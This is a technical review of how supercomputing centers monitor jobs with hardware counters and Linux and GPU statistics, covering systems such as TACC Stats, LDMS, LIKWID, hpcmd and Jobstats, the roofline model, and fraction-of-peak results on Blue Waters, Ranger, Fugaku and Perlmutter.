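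Matching by node and time works only if each node runs one job at a time. When two jobs share a node, the software also needs a record of which cores each job used, and it may be impossible to divide memory traffic between the jobs.

Jones, White and colleagues (2017), in *Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)*, combined the records from Blue Waters' first three and a half years of production. They took running times, nodes and accounts from the scheduler's logs, program names from the logs of Cray's launch command, and node activity from LDMS. The data came to about 95 TB and covered some 4.6 million jobs. Processing it took 35,000 node-hours, as much as the whole machine delivers in about 80 minutes. They also set up a pipeline to process later jobs automatically. They estimated how busy the processors were from the clock cycles recorded by the counters.

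One job may also contain several runs of one or more programs. Su and colleagues give the example of a job that holds four nodes but uses only three of them, for four runs of different sizes, and then spends a while on commands that don't need the nodes at all. RUR writes separate records for each run, all with the same job number. To get the share of processor time that the job left idle, its records have to be added up:

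idle share = 1 − (processor time of all runs) ÷ (elapsed time × cores assigned)

If a job holds 128 cores for ten hours and its runs use 640 core-hours of processor time, the idle share is 50%. The elapsed time and the list of nodes come from the accounting database that Baer and Johnson built.

### SUPReMM and XDMoD: from readings to reports

Because few people want to look at raw readings, many centers in the United States present the data through XDMoD, a website and database that the University at Buffalo developed to audit the use of XSEDE's machines. *Open XDMoD* (Palmer, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) describes an open-source version that individual centers can install.

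Basic monitoring needs only the scheduler's logs. Usually once a day, a program extracts each job's owner, running time and number of cores, and checks for errors such as a running time that doesn't match the start and end times. Other programs then link the jobs to users, projects and departments, and calculate totals by day, month and year. Because the totals are already calculated, a chart of several years of jobs takes 2 to 4 seconds to produce instead of one or two minutes.

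A related project, SUPReMM, adds data on what the jobs did. It can use TACC Stats or several other collectors, and it attaches the results to the same job records. A center can then break down memory use, cycles per instruction and FLOP rate (if recorded) by user, program or field of science, just as it breaks down hours.

The software shows different information to the public, users, project leaders, center staff and the center's director. For users, Browne and colleagues plot the eight metrics as an octagon, scaled so that a job mix with average values on Ranger has every corner at 1. The octagons for the five heaviest users had very different shapes. One user's jobs had a high FLOP rate and heavy network traffic, while another's often left processors idle and mostly read and wrote files. For application developers, Browne and colleagues compare three molecular-dynamics packages and suggest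 looking into AMBER, which left processors idle more than the other two did.

Support staff mostly look for jobs that have gone wrong. At Buffalo, the software flagged a job that was using less than 35% of the processor time on its 12-core nodes. A specialist worked with the user, and a similar job then used nearly 100%.

TACC's nightly tests use simple thresholds. One flags any job that averages more than one clock cycle per instruction, compared with an average of about 0.6 on Stampede. In early 2014, this test flagged a black hole simulation program that a single user had developed. The user had compiled it without optimization, and one of its 512 processes spent time merging and deleting files unnecessarily. After the staff fixed both problems, a typical run took 14 hours instead of 19. Another test found a user who had requested seven nodes for a program that could run on only one.

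The staff collected these data without the users' help, but often needed that help to interpret the data. A user may leave half of a node's cores idle on purpose so that the others have more memory. Evans and colleagues therefore try to find out how many cores the user meant to use, and skip some tests if they can't. They also contact the user before they work on the code, because many users have reasons for running a program inefficiently.

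### Equivalents in Germany

Large German centers had their own monitoring systems by the 2000s, but these were hard to install elsewhere. In 2017, the Erlangen group behind LIKWID offered smaller centers a set of monitoring components. *LIKWID Monitoring Stack* (Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the set as beta software that several German centers were testing.

Its main part is a router, a program that receives all the readings on their way to the database. When a job starts, the nodes or a management server send the router the job's number and the names of its nodes. The router keeps these names in a table and adds the job number to every reading from those nodes until it receives a signal that the job has ended. The daemons on the nodes therefore need no information about jobs. The router can also copy a user's readings into a separate database for that user.

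Users and administrators see charts that update while the job runs, so they can stop a broken job early. In one example, the floating-point rate and memory bandwidth of a four-node job both stayed below their thresholds for more than ten minutes. Requiring both to be low makes sense because a program that is only moving data may do little arithmetic and still be working properly.

ClusterCockpit, another package for computing centers, has a collector that can use LIKWID to read the counters. According to its documentation (ClusterCockpit, 2022), the collector can also receive readings from elsewhere and pass them on, as the LIKWID router does. Its developers expect each center to do some work of its own, since machines and their configurations differ.

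The Max Planck Computing and Data Facility (MPCDF) in Garching decided that the existing systems depended too much on the centers that had built them. *MPCDF HPC Performance Monitoring System* (Stanisic and Reuter, 2019) describes the facility's alternative, which reuses tools it already had. A daemon called hpcmd reads the counters through perf, a standard Linux tool, and gets the job's details from Slurm. It writes the results to the node's system log, which the facility was already collecting and searching with the commercial product Splunk.

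Two machines with about 4,200 nodes in total produce 1.8 GiB of data a day, with each node recording up to 3 KiB every ten minutes. This is about as much per node as on Ranger. Stanisic and Reuter saw no need to delete any of it after nearly a year. They normally don't monitor nodes that several jobs share, because those readings would be much harder to interpret.

This system's display centers on the FLOP rate. Support staff start from a chart that shows every job as a circle. The circle's vertical position shows the job's FLOP/s, its horizontal position shows the arithmetic intensity, and its size shows the core-hours. A large circle near the bottom is a job that used a lot of machine time for little arithmetic, and its position also suggests whether memory bandwidth could be the reason. Some of these jobs had hung. One user's jobs often kept their nodes without doing useful work, and the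 user fixed the program after the staff sent the charts.

Users can download a PDF report on each job, but for security and data-protection reasons they can't search the database. They can switch off hpcmd during a job if they need the counters for their own tools. Allowing this does the facility little harm because its users have no reason to hide their operations, but they would have a reason if it charged by the operation.

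### Jobstats: monitoring without operation counts

*Jobstats* (Plazonic, Halverson and Comi, 2023) describes a system that monitors about 100,000 processor cores and 500 GPUs at Princeton University, mainly using statistics from Linux and from Nvidia's GPUs. Slurm places each job's processes in a control group, and Linux keeps totals of the processor time and memory each group uses. Every 30 seconds, a central server collects these totals, the number of the job using each GPU, and that GPU's utilization, memory, temperature and power.

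| System | Interval | Main sources | How a reading gets its job number | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACC Stats, 2014 | 10 minutes | Hardware counters, Linux | The collector adds it on the node | Center's consultants |
| LDMS on Blue Waters | 1 minute | Hardware counters, Linux, network | Analysts match node and time with the scheduler's log | Staff and users |
| LIKWID Monitoring Stack | Depends on the collector | Hardware counters, Linux | A router adds it on the way to the database | Users and administrators |
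| MPCDF | 10 minutes | Hardware counters, Linux, network | The daemon gets it from Slurm | Staff; users receive reports |
| Jobstats | 30 seconds | Linux, Nvidia GPUs | Linux keeps separate totals for each job; Slurm supplies the number for GPUs | Users, group leaders and staff |

On shared nodes, Linux control groups record each job's processor time and memory separately. But eleven of the seventeen quantities that Jobstats displays, such as network traffic, describe the whole node rather than a single job. The method for GPUs also fails if several jobs share a GPU.

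Processor time is much easier to collect than operation counts, because it means the same thing on every chip and needs no special registers. It is also much less informative about arithmetic, because Linux counts a core as busy while it waits for data from memory. A program can therefore use 100% of its processor time and still run at a few percent of theoretical peak. This hardly matters for Princeton's purposes. Its system emails users whose jobs leave a GPU completely idle, request far too much memory or run a serial program on several cores. By default, it also emails any of the 15 heaviest users whose utilization is below 60% on processors or 15% on GPUs.

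The detailed readings stay in the database for several months. For longer storage, a script summarizes each job when it ends, compresses the summary and saves it in a comment field of Slurm's accounting database. Princeton's record of how long a job held its nodes therefore also includes measurements of how the job used them. The summaries average fewer than 50 characters for small jobs and reach about 5,000 for large ones. A count of the job's floating-point operations would add about 20 characters.

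## What fraction of peak do production jobs reach on CPU machines?

Most production work on CPU machines runs at a small fraction of theoretical peak. Ranger, one of the Texas machines with TACC Stats, averaged less than 3.5% over 20 months. Well-prepared runs on Blue Waters reached 3% to 24%. Inefficient programming is part of the reason, but many programs also need more data per operation than a node's memory can deliver, and others spend much of their time waiting for data from other nodes.

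### Five programs on Blue Waters

A standard Blue Waters node has two processors, each with eight floating-point units. In one cycle, a unit can complete two vector multiply-adds on two double-precision numbers each, which makes eight operations. The expected clock speed was 2.45 billion cycles per second, so the peak of a node is

16 units × 8 operations × 2.45 billion cycles/s = 313.6 billion FLOP/s.

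The clock speed varies with the load, so the real maximum can be about 6% higher or lower. Bauer and colleagues used the counters to find the average rates of five programs:

| Program | Field | Nodes | Billion FLOP/s per node | Share of 313.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWChem | Chemistry | 100 | 9.7 | 3% |
| MILC | Particle physics | 108 | 11 | 3.5% |
| NAMD | Molecular dynamics | 100 | 35 | 11% |
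| VPIC | Plasma physics | 144 | 60 | 19% |
| PPM | Astrophysics | 132 | 75 | 24% |

The figure for PPM overstates how close it came to peak. PPM uses single precision, for which the node's peak is twice as high, and it reached only about 12% of that peak. NAMD worked mostly in double precision. MILC can use either, and the counter on this chip adds the two together.

The programs in these five runs come from the benchmark suite that the center used to test the machine, not from a sample of its workload. Specialists had tuned several of them, and in each run the processes and their data were carefully placed on the node's cores and memory. An ordinary user's program, launched with default settings, would probably do worse.

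The rate also depends on what a program is calculating. The NWChem run used a method called "singles and doubles". A more accurate method adds a "triples" phase, which is mostly matrix multiplication. In *Analyses and Modeling of Applications Used to Demonstrate Sustained Petascale Performance*, Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues measured 6.9 billion FLOP/s per process in the triples phase and 1.2 billion in singles and doubles. A chemist who chose the more accurate method would therefore appear to be using the machine far more efficiently.

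### Ranger, Lonestar4 and Stampede

Browne and colleagues provide data on much larger sets of jobs. They left out jobs shorter than about ten minutes, the interval between TACC Stats readings.

| Machine | Period | Jobs | Processor time in use | Floating-point rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | June 2011 to January 2013 | 521,010 | 90% on average | Under 20 trillion FLOP/s |
| Lonestar4 | November 2011 to January 2013 | 337,011 | 85% on average | Not comparable |
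| Stampede | January to October 2013 | Not given | 95–100% for most jobs | Not comparable |

The two averages for processor time weight each job by its node-hours, while the figure for Stampede counts every job equally. Ranger's floating-point rate is a total for the whole machine, averaged over time. Each of its 3,936 nodes had 16 cores, which could do four double-precision operations per cycle at 2.3 billion cycles per second. The machine's peak was therefore

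3,936 × 16 × 4 × 2.3 billion ≈ 579 trillion FLOP/s.

An average below 20 trillion is less than 3.5% of peak, about the same fraction as on NASA's SP2 fifteen years earlier. The highest readings stayed below 50 trillion, or 9% of peak, though short bursts between readings could have been faster.

Idle processors explain little of this gap. If Ranger's cores were busy 90% of the time, they ran at no more than about 4% of peak during that time. The counts cover SSE instructions, which most programs on such chips use for floating-point work, and they don't separate single from double precision. Any single-precision work would lower the fraction further if it were measured against the higher single-precision peak.

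The other two machines had Intel processors, whose counters recorded different events, so Browne and colleagues warn against comparing floating-point rates across the three machines. Lu, Browne and colleagues report two strange contrasts between Ranger and Lonestar4 in *Comprehensive Job Level Resource Usage Measurement and Analysis for XSEDE HPC Systems*. Jobs longer than 10,000 seconds had FLOP rates about 50% higher than shorter jobs on Ranger, but much lower on Lonestar4. Molecular biology jobs had very low rates on Lonestar4 but not on Ranger. The event counted on Lonestar4 was not SSE operations. If the count left those out entirely, well-optimized programs would have looked slow, which might explain both contrasts.

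### The roofline model

A processor can do arithmetic only as fast as its data arrive. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, turns this into an upper limit on a program's speed:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of rate against arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory), the limit rises in a straight line and then becomes flat at a corner called the ridge point. Programs to the left of the ridge point are memory-bound, and those to the right are compute-bound.

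A Blue Waters node has four memory areas, each with a theoretical bandwidth of 25.6 billion bytes per second, or 102.4 billion in all. The ridge point is therefore 313.6 ÷ 102.4 ≈ 3.1 operations per byte. A double-precision number takes up eight bytes, so a program can reach peak only if it does at least about 25 operations for every number it moves to or from memory.

Many common calculations do far fewer. Suppose a program multiplies every number in a long list by a constant and adds the result to the corresponding number in a second list. For each pair of numbers, it does two operations, reads 16 bytes and writes 8. Its arithmetic intensity is 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.083 operations per byte, so its limit is

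min(313.6, 0.083 × 102.4) ≈ 8.5 billion FLOP/s,

or 2.7% of peak. Real memory can't sustain its theoretical bandwidth either. AMD's own test of this calculation, which programmers call triad, reached 75 billion bytes per second on a node with two such processors. That lowers the limit to about 6.3 billion FLOP/s, or 2% of peak. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues measured 156 million FLOP/s per core, which comes to 5 billion for a node's 32 cores, or 1.6% of peak. A better programmer could do little to improve this.

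Precision affects a program's speed but not the fraction of peak it reaches. *Performance prediction of finite-difference solvers for different computer architectures* (2016) notes that changing from single to double precision halves the intensity, because each number takes up twice as many bytes. Triad could therefore run twice as fast in single precision, but the single-precision peak is also twice as high, so triad would still be limited to 2.7% of peak.

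The model can also be applied to the five production runs on Blue Waters. The table below shows the sum of the average read traffic that Bauer and colleagues report for each of the node's memory areas.

| Program | Billion bytes read per second | Operations per byte read | Roofline limit, billion FLOP/s | Share of limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWChem | 4.9 | 2.0 | 201 | 5% |
| MILC | 25.7 | 0.43 | 44 | 25% |
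| NAMD | 4.3 | 8.2 | 313.6 | 11% |
| VPIC | 12.2 | 4.9 | 313.6 | 19% |
| PPM | 9.7 | 7.7 | 313.6 | 24% |

Memory bandwidth doesn't explain most of these low rates. MILC is clearly on the memory-bound side, but even it used only a quarter of the theoretical bandwidth. NWChem could have run 20 times as fast before it reached its limit. The table leaves out writes, and including them would lower the intensities somewhat. One-minute averages can also hide short bursts in which a program uses all the bandwidth. Still, something else must have slowed these programs down much of the time.

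Measurements of intensity also depend on where the traffic is counted. Before the machine was complete, Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues studied the most important parts of several programs separately. These parts averaged 15% of peak and only 0.43 operations per byte. For NAMD, the range was 0.1 to 0.4 operations per byte, far below the 8.2 in the table. In slides on the same work, they note that their counter seemed to record second-level cache misses. Much of that data would have come from the third-level cache, not memory, so the programs looked more memory-bound than they were.

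### Fugaku's 24 million jobs

Japan's Fugaku has a much larger public record. *F-DATA* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2024) covers about 24 million jobs from March 2021 to April 2024 and includes their floating-point rates and memory bandwidth.

*MCBound*, by Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, applied the roofline model to 2.2 million Fugaku jobs that ran between December 2023 and March 2024. For each job, it divided operations by bytes moved and compared the result with Fugaku's ridge point. A Fugaku node has a double-precision peak of about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 1.024 trillion bytes per second, so the ridge point is about 3.3 operations per byte. Blue Waters has a similar ridge point, because Fugaku's peak and bandwidth per node are both roughly ten times as high.

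The great majority of the jobs were memory-bound. But each job counts once, so a short test on one node has the same weight as a day-long simulation on thousands. The result therefore doesn't show what share of Fugaku's node-hours went to memory-bound work.

"Memory-bound" in this study means low arithmetic intensity, so the label doesn't show how fast the jobs ran. A job with one operation per byte could reach 30% of peak if it used all the memory bandwidth, but it might use hardly any. The NWChem run on Blue Waters would count as memory-bound by the same rule, although it used only about 5% of the memory bandwidth.

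That is good enough for the study's purpose, which was to predict a job's type before it starts so that the scheduler could, for example, run a memory-bound job and a compute-bound job on the same node. Antici and colleagues also found that users ran many compute-bound jobs at the default clock speed of 2.0 GHz instead of the faster 2.2 GHz. The published peak assumes the faster setting, so these jobs could not have reached more than 91% of it.

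Researchers could use F-DATA to calculate a fraction of peak for the whole machine, weighted by node-hours. Some use it for other questions. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026), for instance, uses only the running times and exit codes from the measurements made during and after each job.

### Waiting, idle cores and unvectorized code

Memory can slow a program down even when most of its bandwidth is unused. On Blue Waters test hardware, a single core read data at 3.8 billion bytes per second when the data were in order, but at about an eighth of that rate when they were scattered. Each scattered read took about 110 nanoseconds, long enough for a core to do more than 1,000 operations at peak. MILC often reads data in an irregular order, which is probably one reason it was slow.

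Programs that run on many nodes also have to exchange data. To calculate some of the forces between atoms, NAMD has every node send data to every other. As the number of nodes grows, each node has less arithmetic to do, and eventually communication takes up most of the time. The singles-and-doubles phase of NWChem also involves frequent, time-consuming exchanges. Lu and colleagues found that jobs on more than 20 nodes had lower FLOP rates than smaller jobs, on both Ranger and Lonestar4. Communication software often keeps checking for new messages while it waits, so the operating system can count a waiting core as fully busy. This may partly explain why Ranger's processors were 90% busy but did so little arithmetic.

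One slow node can hold up all the others. Bauer and colleagues compared seven runs of the same program on 20 nodes. Four runs succeeded, and three failed to finish in time. All nodes had similar FLOP rates throughout the successful runs, but their rates diverged during the failed ones.

Some jobs leave cores idle. On all three Texas machines, clusters of jobs used exactly one core per node. On a 16-core node, such a job can't exceed 6.25% of peak. One heavy user of Ranger left processors idle 87% of the time. Browne and colleagues found very few cases of users leaving cores idle to get more memory per process. Another job ran the molecular-dynamics program GROMACS on two nodes, but one node did almost nothing because the user had launched the program incorrectly. Correcting the command improved performance by 50–60%.

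A processor also reaches its theoretical peak only if every instruction is a vector multiply-add. On Blue Waters, code without vector instructions can reach at most half of the double-precision peak, and code that also has no multiply-adds can reach only a quarter. Fugaku's vectors are four times as wide, so such code could reach only a sixteenth of peak there, or about 6%. A program moved to a machine with wider vectors can therefore reach a lower fraction of peak without running any slower.

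Programs also do a lot of work that isn't floating-point arithmetic, such as comparing values and calculating addresses. In the part of the weather model WRF that simulates clouds and rain, each core completed 2.6 billion instructions per second but only 0.59 billion floating-point operations. The code has many branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result.

The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose a job on Blue Waters uses half the floating-point units, has no vector instructions or multiply-adds, and waits for other nodes 40% of the time. It can reach at most 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 7.5% of peak, even if its data always arrive on time.

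### Why Linpack comes close to peak

The Linpack benchmark solves a large set of equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. For N equations, this takes about (2/3)N³ operations on a table of N² numbers. Doubling N quadruples the size of the table but requires about eight times as many operations, so the average number of operations per table entry roughly doubles.

The table is far too big for the processor's cache, so the software works on small square blocks. Multiplying two blocks of b × b numbers takes 2b³ operations. If the result stays in the cache, the processor has to load only the two blocks, or 16b² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is then

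2b³ ÷ 16b² = b/8 operations per byte.

Multiplying matrices in blocks of 100 × 100 numbers gives 12.5 operations per byte, four times what a Blue Waters node needs to be compute-bound. The blocks also fit easily in the node's caches. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues measured 7.9 billion FLOP/s per core for matrix multiplication, which is 81% of peak and about 50 times the rate of triad on the same chip.

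Linpack reached 68% of peak on a smaller machine described in *BOPS, Not FLOPS!* (2018). The machine had a peak of 57.6 billion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 13.8 billion bytes per second. Linpack was compute-bound, because it did 6.1 operations per byte and the memory could therefore have supported 84 billion FLOP/s, which is more than the machine's peak.

Larger problems also help hide a slow network, so a machine's Linpack result mostly follows its theoretical peak. Few applications reuse their data as much as Linpack does. A simulation of heat or air flow typically updates each point from a few neighbors and then moves on to the next. In one such test on Blue Waters hardware, each core ran at 2.5 billion FLOP/s when the data fit in the cache but at only 0.46 billion when the data came from memory.

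The choice of benchmark can change which machine ranks highest. In November 2024, Fugaku ranked sixth on the Linpack-based TOP500 list but first on HPCG, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in HPCG and Graph500 rankings* (2024). HPCG uses calculation methods common in real applications.

The Blue Waters project aimed to average more than 1 quadrillion FLOP/s on its application suite, roughly a tenth of the machine's peak of more than 10 quadrillion. It explicitly did not aim for the highest possible Linpack score.

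### Fraction of peak and scientific efficiency

A job can reach a low fraction of peak and still use the machine well. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues see room for improvement when a program both reaches a low fraction of peak and uses little of the memory or network bandwidth. By this standard, triad uses the hardware well, but the NWChem run may not. The LIKWID Monitoring Stack uses a similar test to find broken jobs.

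A job that reaches a high fraction of peak can also be wasteful, because some methods do far more arithmetic than the problem needs. A program's running time is its number of operations divided by its rate in operations per second, so a method that runs at a lower rate still finishes sooner if it reduces the number of operations by a larger factor.

Suppose a program calculates the temperature at 10,000 points along a rod. Each point depends only on its two neighbors, so almost all the coefficients in the program's equations are zero. A Linpack-style method that ignores this does about 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations. A Blue Waters node would take 2.6 seconds to do them at its measured matrix-multiplication speed, which is 81% of peak. A method that skips the zeros needs about eight operations per point, or 80,000 in total. On a single core running at 1% of that core's peak, it would finish in less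 than a millisecond, about 3,000 times as fast as the first method, while using 0.03% of the node's peak.

A better algorithm can finish sooner by doing fewer operations, but doing fewer operations doesn't guarantee a shorter run. A method that needs half the operations but runs at a fifth of the rate takes two and a half times as long. Parallel programs sometimes finish sooner by doing more operations, because repeating a calculation on several nodes can be quicker than sending the result over the network.

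Switching to a more efficient algorithm can leave the fraction of peak almost unchanged. The MILC benchmark used an algorithm that was no longer the most efficient available. According to Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues, the main parts of the newer algorithms are very similar, if not identical, to those of the one in the benchmark. A physicist who switched to a newer algorithm could therefore get results sooner while the counters showed about the same FLOP rate.

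Such differences mattered for the acceptance test because a manufacturer could have raised its score by adding unnecessary arithmetic. In their slides, Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues call performance counters "not reliable" for this purpose because they also count operations the program didn't need to do. The test therefore used a "reference FLOP count", the smallest number of operations needed to solve the problem on a single core. Dividing this fixed number by the running time gives a rate that rises only when the program finishes sooner.

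If the full problem couldn't run on a single core, the testers could run it on at least five different numbers of cores, the largest at least 1,000 times the smallest, and show that the operation count stayed the same. This was practical for a dozen benchmarks with fixed inputs, but it would be much harder for millions of production jobs, because the center usually doesn't know what problem each job is solving or how few operations would be enough to solve it.

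## What have counters shown about jobs on GPU machines?

Centers rarely count the operations of GPU jobs directly, because an exact count usually requires a profiler. Instead, they record how busy each part of the GPU was and estimate the operations from that. Two studies used such estimates on Perlmutter, a machine at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California. One classified 46% of its samples as memory-bound, but the other classified 88% of its samples that way.

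### From activity to operations

Nvidia's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reports activity metrics. Each one gives the fraction of cycles in which a certain part of the GPU was busy, averaged over a short interval. There are metrics for double precision (FP64), single precision (FP32) and half precision (FP16, or 16-bit numbers), for the memory, and for the tensor cores, which are special units for multiplying matrices. The estimate is

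operations = activity × peak rate × time.

Perlmutter's GPUs are Nvidia A100s, which have a double-precision peak of 9.7 trillion FLOP/s without the tensor cores. If FP64 activity averages 10% for an hour, the estimated rate is 0.97 trillion FLOP/s and the total is

0.1 × 9.7 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP.

The real total may be only half of this, because the peak is calculated as if every instruction were a fused multiply-add (FMA). A program that only adds keeps the unit just as busy but does half the arithmetic, or about 0.49 trillion FLOP/s. Branches in a program can also make the estimate too high, because an Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32 and the unit counts as active even if the program has switched off most of the threads in a group.

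The same method gives the memory traffic. The 40 GB version of the A100 has a peak memory bandwidth of 1.555 trillion bytes per second, so a memory activity of 30% means about 0.47 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic intensity in this example is 0.97 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2 operations per byte, or about 1 without FMA. The balance point, where the two limits of the roofline model meet, is 9.7 ÷ 1.555 ≈ 6.2, so the sample is memory-bound either way. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to these metrics, memory activity can't go much above 80% in practice, which would raise the balance point to about 7.8.

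Clock speed is another source of error. Activity is a share of cycles, but a GPU runs fewer cycles per second when it gets too hot or draws too much power. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) therefore multiply activity by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. They tested this on the H100, the A100's successor. During a long matrix multiplication, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for this kind of work, so the uncorrected estimate would have been 35% too high.

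An example in Nvidia's guide suggests a smaller error on the A100. A test program kept the tensor cores 93% active and reached about 253 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the activity by the chip's peak rate gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high, probably because the clock was below its maximum.

For the tensor cores, number format matters far more than clock speed. The table takes the A100's peak rates from Cankur's doctoral thesis on Perlmutter's monitoring data, *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*.

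| Unit and number format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Estimate at 10% activity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 9.7 | 0.97 |
| FP32 | 19.5 | 1.95 |
| Tensor cores, FP64 | 19.5 | 1.95 |
| Tensor cores, TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 155.9 | 15.6 |
| Tensor cores, FP16 | 311.9 | 31.2 |

Perlmutter's monitoring recorded one tensor metric for all number formats, so the same reading can correspond to operation counts that differ by a factor of 16. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor metrics for half precision, double precision and integers on newer Nvidia GPUs.

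### Perlmutter in July 2024

For *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues used the monitoring service LDMS to collect activity metrics from Perlmutter's 40 GB GPUs throughout July 2024. They sampled each GPU once per second, covering over 135,000 jobs and more than 650 applications.

They first ran two test programs whose speed they could measure independently, and found that the activity metrics closely matched the fraction of peak. But in about 15% of the test samples, all the floating-point metrics were exactly zero, even though the program was running steadily and the memory metric was not zero. They treated such readings as invalid and removed every such sample from the month's data.

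They didn't find the cause. One candidate, described in Nvidia's guide, is that DCGM multiplexes metrics that the hardware can't read together, and returns zeros if software requests values too often. The fix also removed moments when a GPU really did no floating-point work because it was waiting for a file or another node, so the results only describe GPUs while they were doing arithmetic.

Multiplying activity by peak and adding up the remaining samples gave this split:

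| Unit | Share of estimated operations |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 35.9% |
| FP64 | 33.4% |
| Tensor cores, assumed to be FP64 | 30.2% |
| FP16 | 0.5% |

Austin and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the operations were in double precision (FP64), but they had to infer the format of the work done on the tensor cores. They inferred FP64 mainly because programs that use half precision on the tensor cores would normally also use the ordinary FP16 units, which were almost unused. They also thought TF32 was rare in simulations.

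The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If just 10% of the tensor activity was in FP16, those cycles would have produced 16 times as many operations as assumed, and FP16 would make up about a third of all operations on the machine. Some of the activity probably was in FP16, since Perlmutter runs machine learning jobs. Cankur searched the commands that started 345,154 Perlmutter jobs in late 2023 for words such as "training" and "pytorch", and classified 2.62% of the jobs as machine learning. The search missed any machine learning job whose command contained none of the words. The jobs it found spent much of their GPU time at high utilization.

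The FP32 share is also uncertain, because that metric includes some integer work. Including it might help explain why the median intensity was 0.06 operations per byte for FP32, compared with 3.2 for FP64. At 0.06 operations per byte, an A100 couldn't exceed 0.5% of its single-precision peak.

### Combining the precisions

A program may use several precisions within the same second. Dividing only its FP64 operations by all its memory traffic then makes the intensity look too low, since some of those bytes belonged to other work. Austin and colleagues therefore defined a combined count, which they call "pseudo-64":

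pseudo-64 operations = 0.25 × FP16 + 0.5 × FP32 + FP64 + tensor

The weights correspond to the size of the numbers, so two single-precision operations count as one double-precision operation.

If the earlier example, with 10% FP64 activity and 30% memory activity, also had 25% FP32 activity, the FP32 units would do about 4.9 trillion FLOP/s.

| Measure | Operations per byte | Balance point | Result |
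|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 2.1 | 6.2 | Memory-bound |
| FP32 only | 10.5 | 12.5 | Memory-bound |
| Pseudo-64 | 7.3 | 6.2 | Compute-bound |

The choice of measure also had a large effect on the real data. In July 2024, 38% of samples were above the balance point, meaning compute-bound, when measured by FP64 alone, compared with 21% by FP32 alone and 54% by the pseudo-64 measure.

The compute-bound share is probably too high. Austin and colleagues note that programs without FMA, or with some threads switched off, do fewer operations than the estimate assumes. Overcounting operations makes the estimated intensity too high, not too low as they write. Counting integer work as FP32 has the same effect. Since the samples formed one broad peak close to the balance point, even a modest correction could move many of them to the memory-bound side.

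The one-second interval can hide short bursts of arithmetic or memory traffic, and this error could go in either direction.

Austin and colleagues also ran four of the benchmarks that NERSC had chosen for its next machine. Together, these had about the same balance of memory-bound and compute-bound samples as the real workload. But their intensities fell into a few narrow peaks, while those of the real workload were spread out, so a center that relied on the benchmarks alone would miss much of the variety.

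### Perlmutter in March 2025

Cankur, Austin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, looked at individual jobs. They used samples taken every ten seconds in March 2025 from both the 40 GB and the 80 GB GPUs, and matched them to jobs by node and time. They left out:

- jobs shorter than three minutes
- jobs by staff, which were often tests or maintenance
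- jobs whose GPUs were in use less than 1% of the time on average
- samples with impossible values, such as a utilization above 100%

This left 75,703 jobs. They classified each sample by its FP64 intensity alone and gave each job the label that applied to most of its samples. By this method, 88% of samples and 81% of jobs were memory-bound.

As with the Fugaku jobs, these labels don't show how fast a job ran. A GPU with 1% FP64 activity and 0.5% memory activity has an intensity of about 12 operations per byte, so it counts as compute-bound even at 1% of peak. Many of the compute-bound jobs used their GPUs very unevenly. In the median compute-bound job, the least steady GPU had an average utilization of 11% of its highest reading, compared with 47% in the median memory-bound job.

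That may also affect the study's finding that memory-bound jobs used more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours. Cankur and colleagues point to the large amount of energy needed to move data. But if many of the compute-bound jobs left their GPUs idle most of the time, they would have used less energy anyway.

The counters also showed a lot of idle hardware. DCGM's utilization metric measures the share of time a GPU was running anything at all, however small. Average utilization was highest, at 47–48%, for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs. For larger jobs, the median was only about 20%, plausibly because they spent more time exchanging data and waiting. Perlmutter gives each job whole nodes of four GPUs, so a user who needs one GPU still gets four. About 85% of jobs ran on a single node, and 12% of those jobs never used three of its GPUs.

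The study also has evidence on the precision of tensor work. Of the 75,703 jobs, 7,157 used the tensor cores but had almost no activity on the FP64 units. Some of them may have done a little FP64 work below the threshold for "almost no activity", but many were probably training or running AI models in lower precision. If July 2024 had a similar mix of jobs, Austin and colleagues' split would understate the number of low-precision operations.

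### Why the two results differ

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | July 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Pseudo-64 | FP64 only |
| Samples with no floating-point activity | Removed | No filter described |
| Interval | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| GPUs | 40 GB | 40 GB and 80 GB |
| Compute-bound samples | 54% | 12% |

Austin and colleagues applied both measures to the same data, so the effect of the measure is the only one established. Changing from pseudo-64 to FP64 alone lowers the compute-bound share in July 2024 from 54% to 38%, which accounts for 16 of the 42 percentage points between the studies. The other 26 points must come from the remaining differences, whose effects can only be inferred.

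The treatment of zeros could be the largest of these. Under Cankur and colleagues' rule, a sample with no FP64 activity is memory-bound by default, whatever the GPU was doing. If this were the only remaining difference, 68% of their samples would need to have no FP64 activity to lower the share from 38% to 12%. If faulty readings affected 15% of samples, as in the calibration tests, they would lower the share only to about 32%. But GPUs were in use less than half the time on average, and some jobs used only other precisions, which together could account for most of the remaining zeros.

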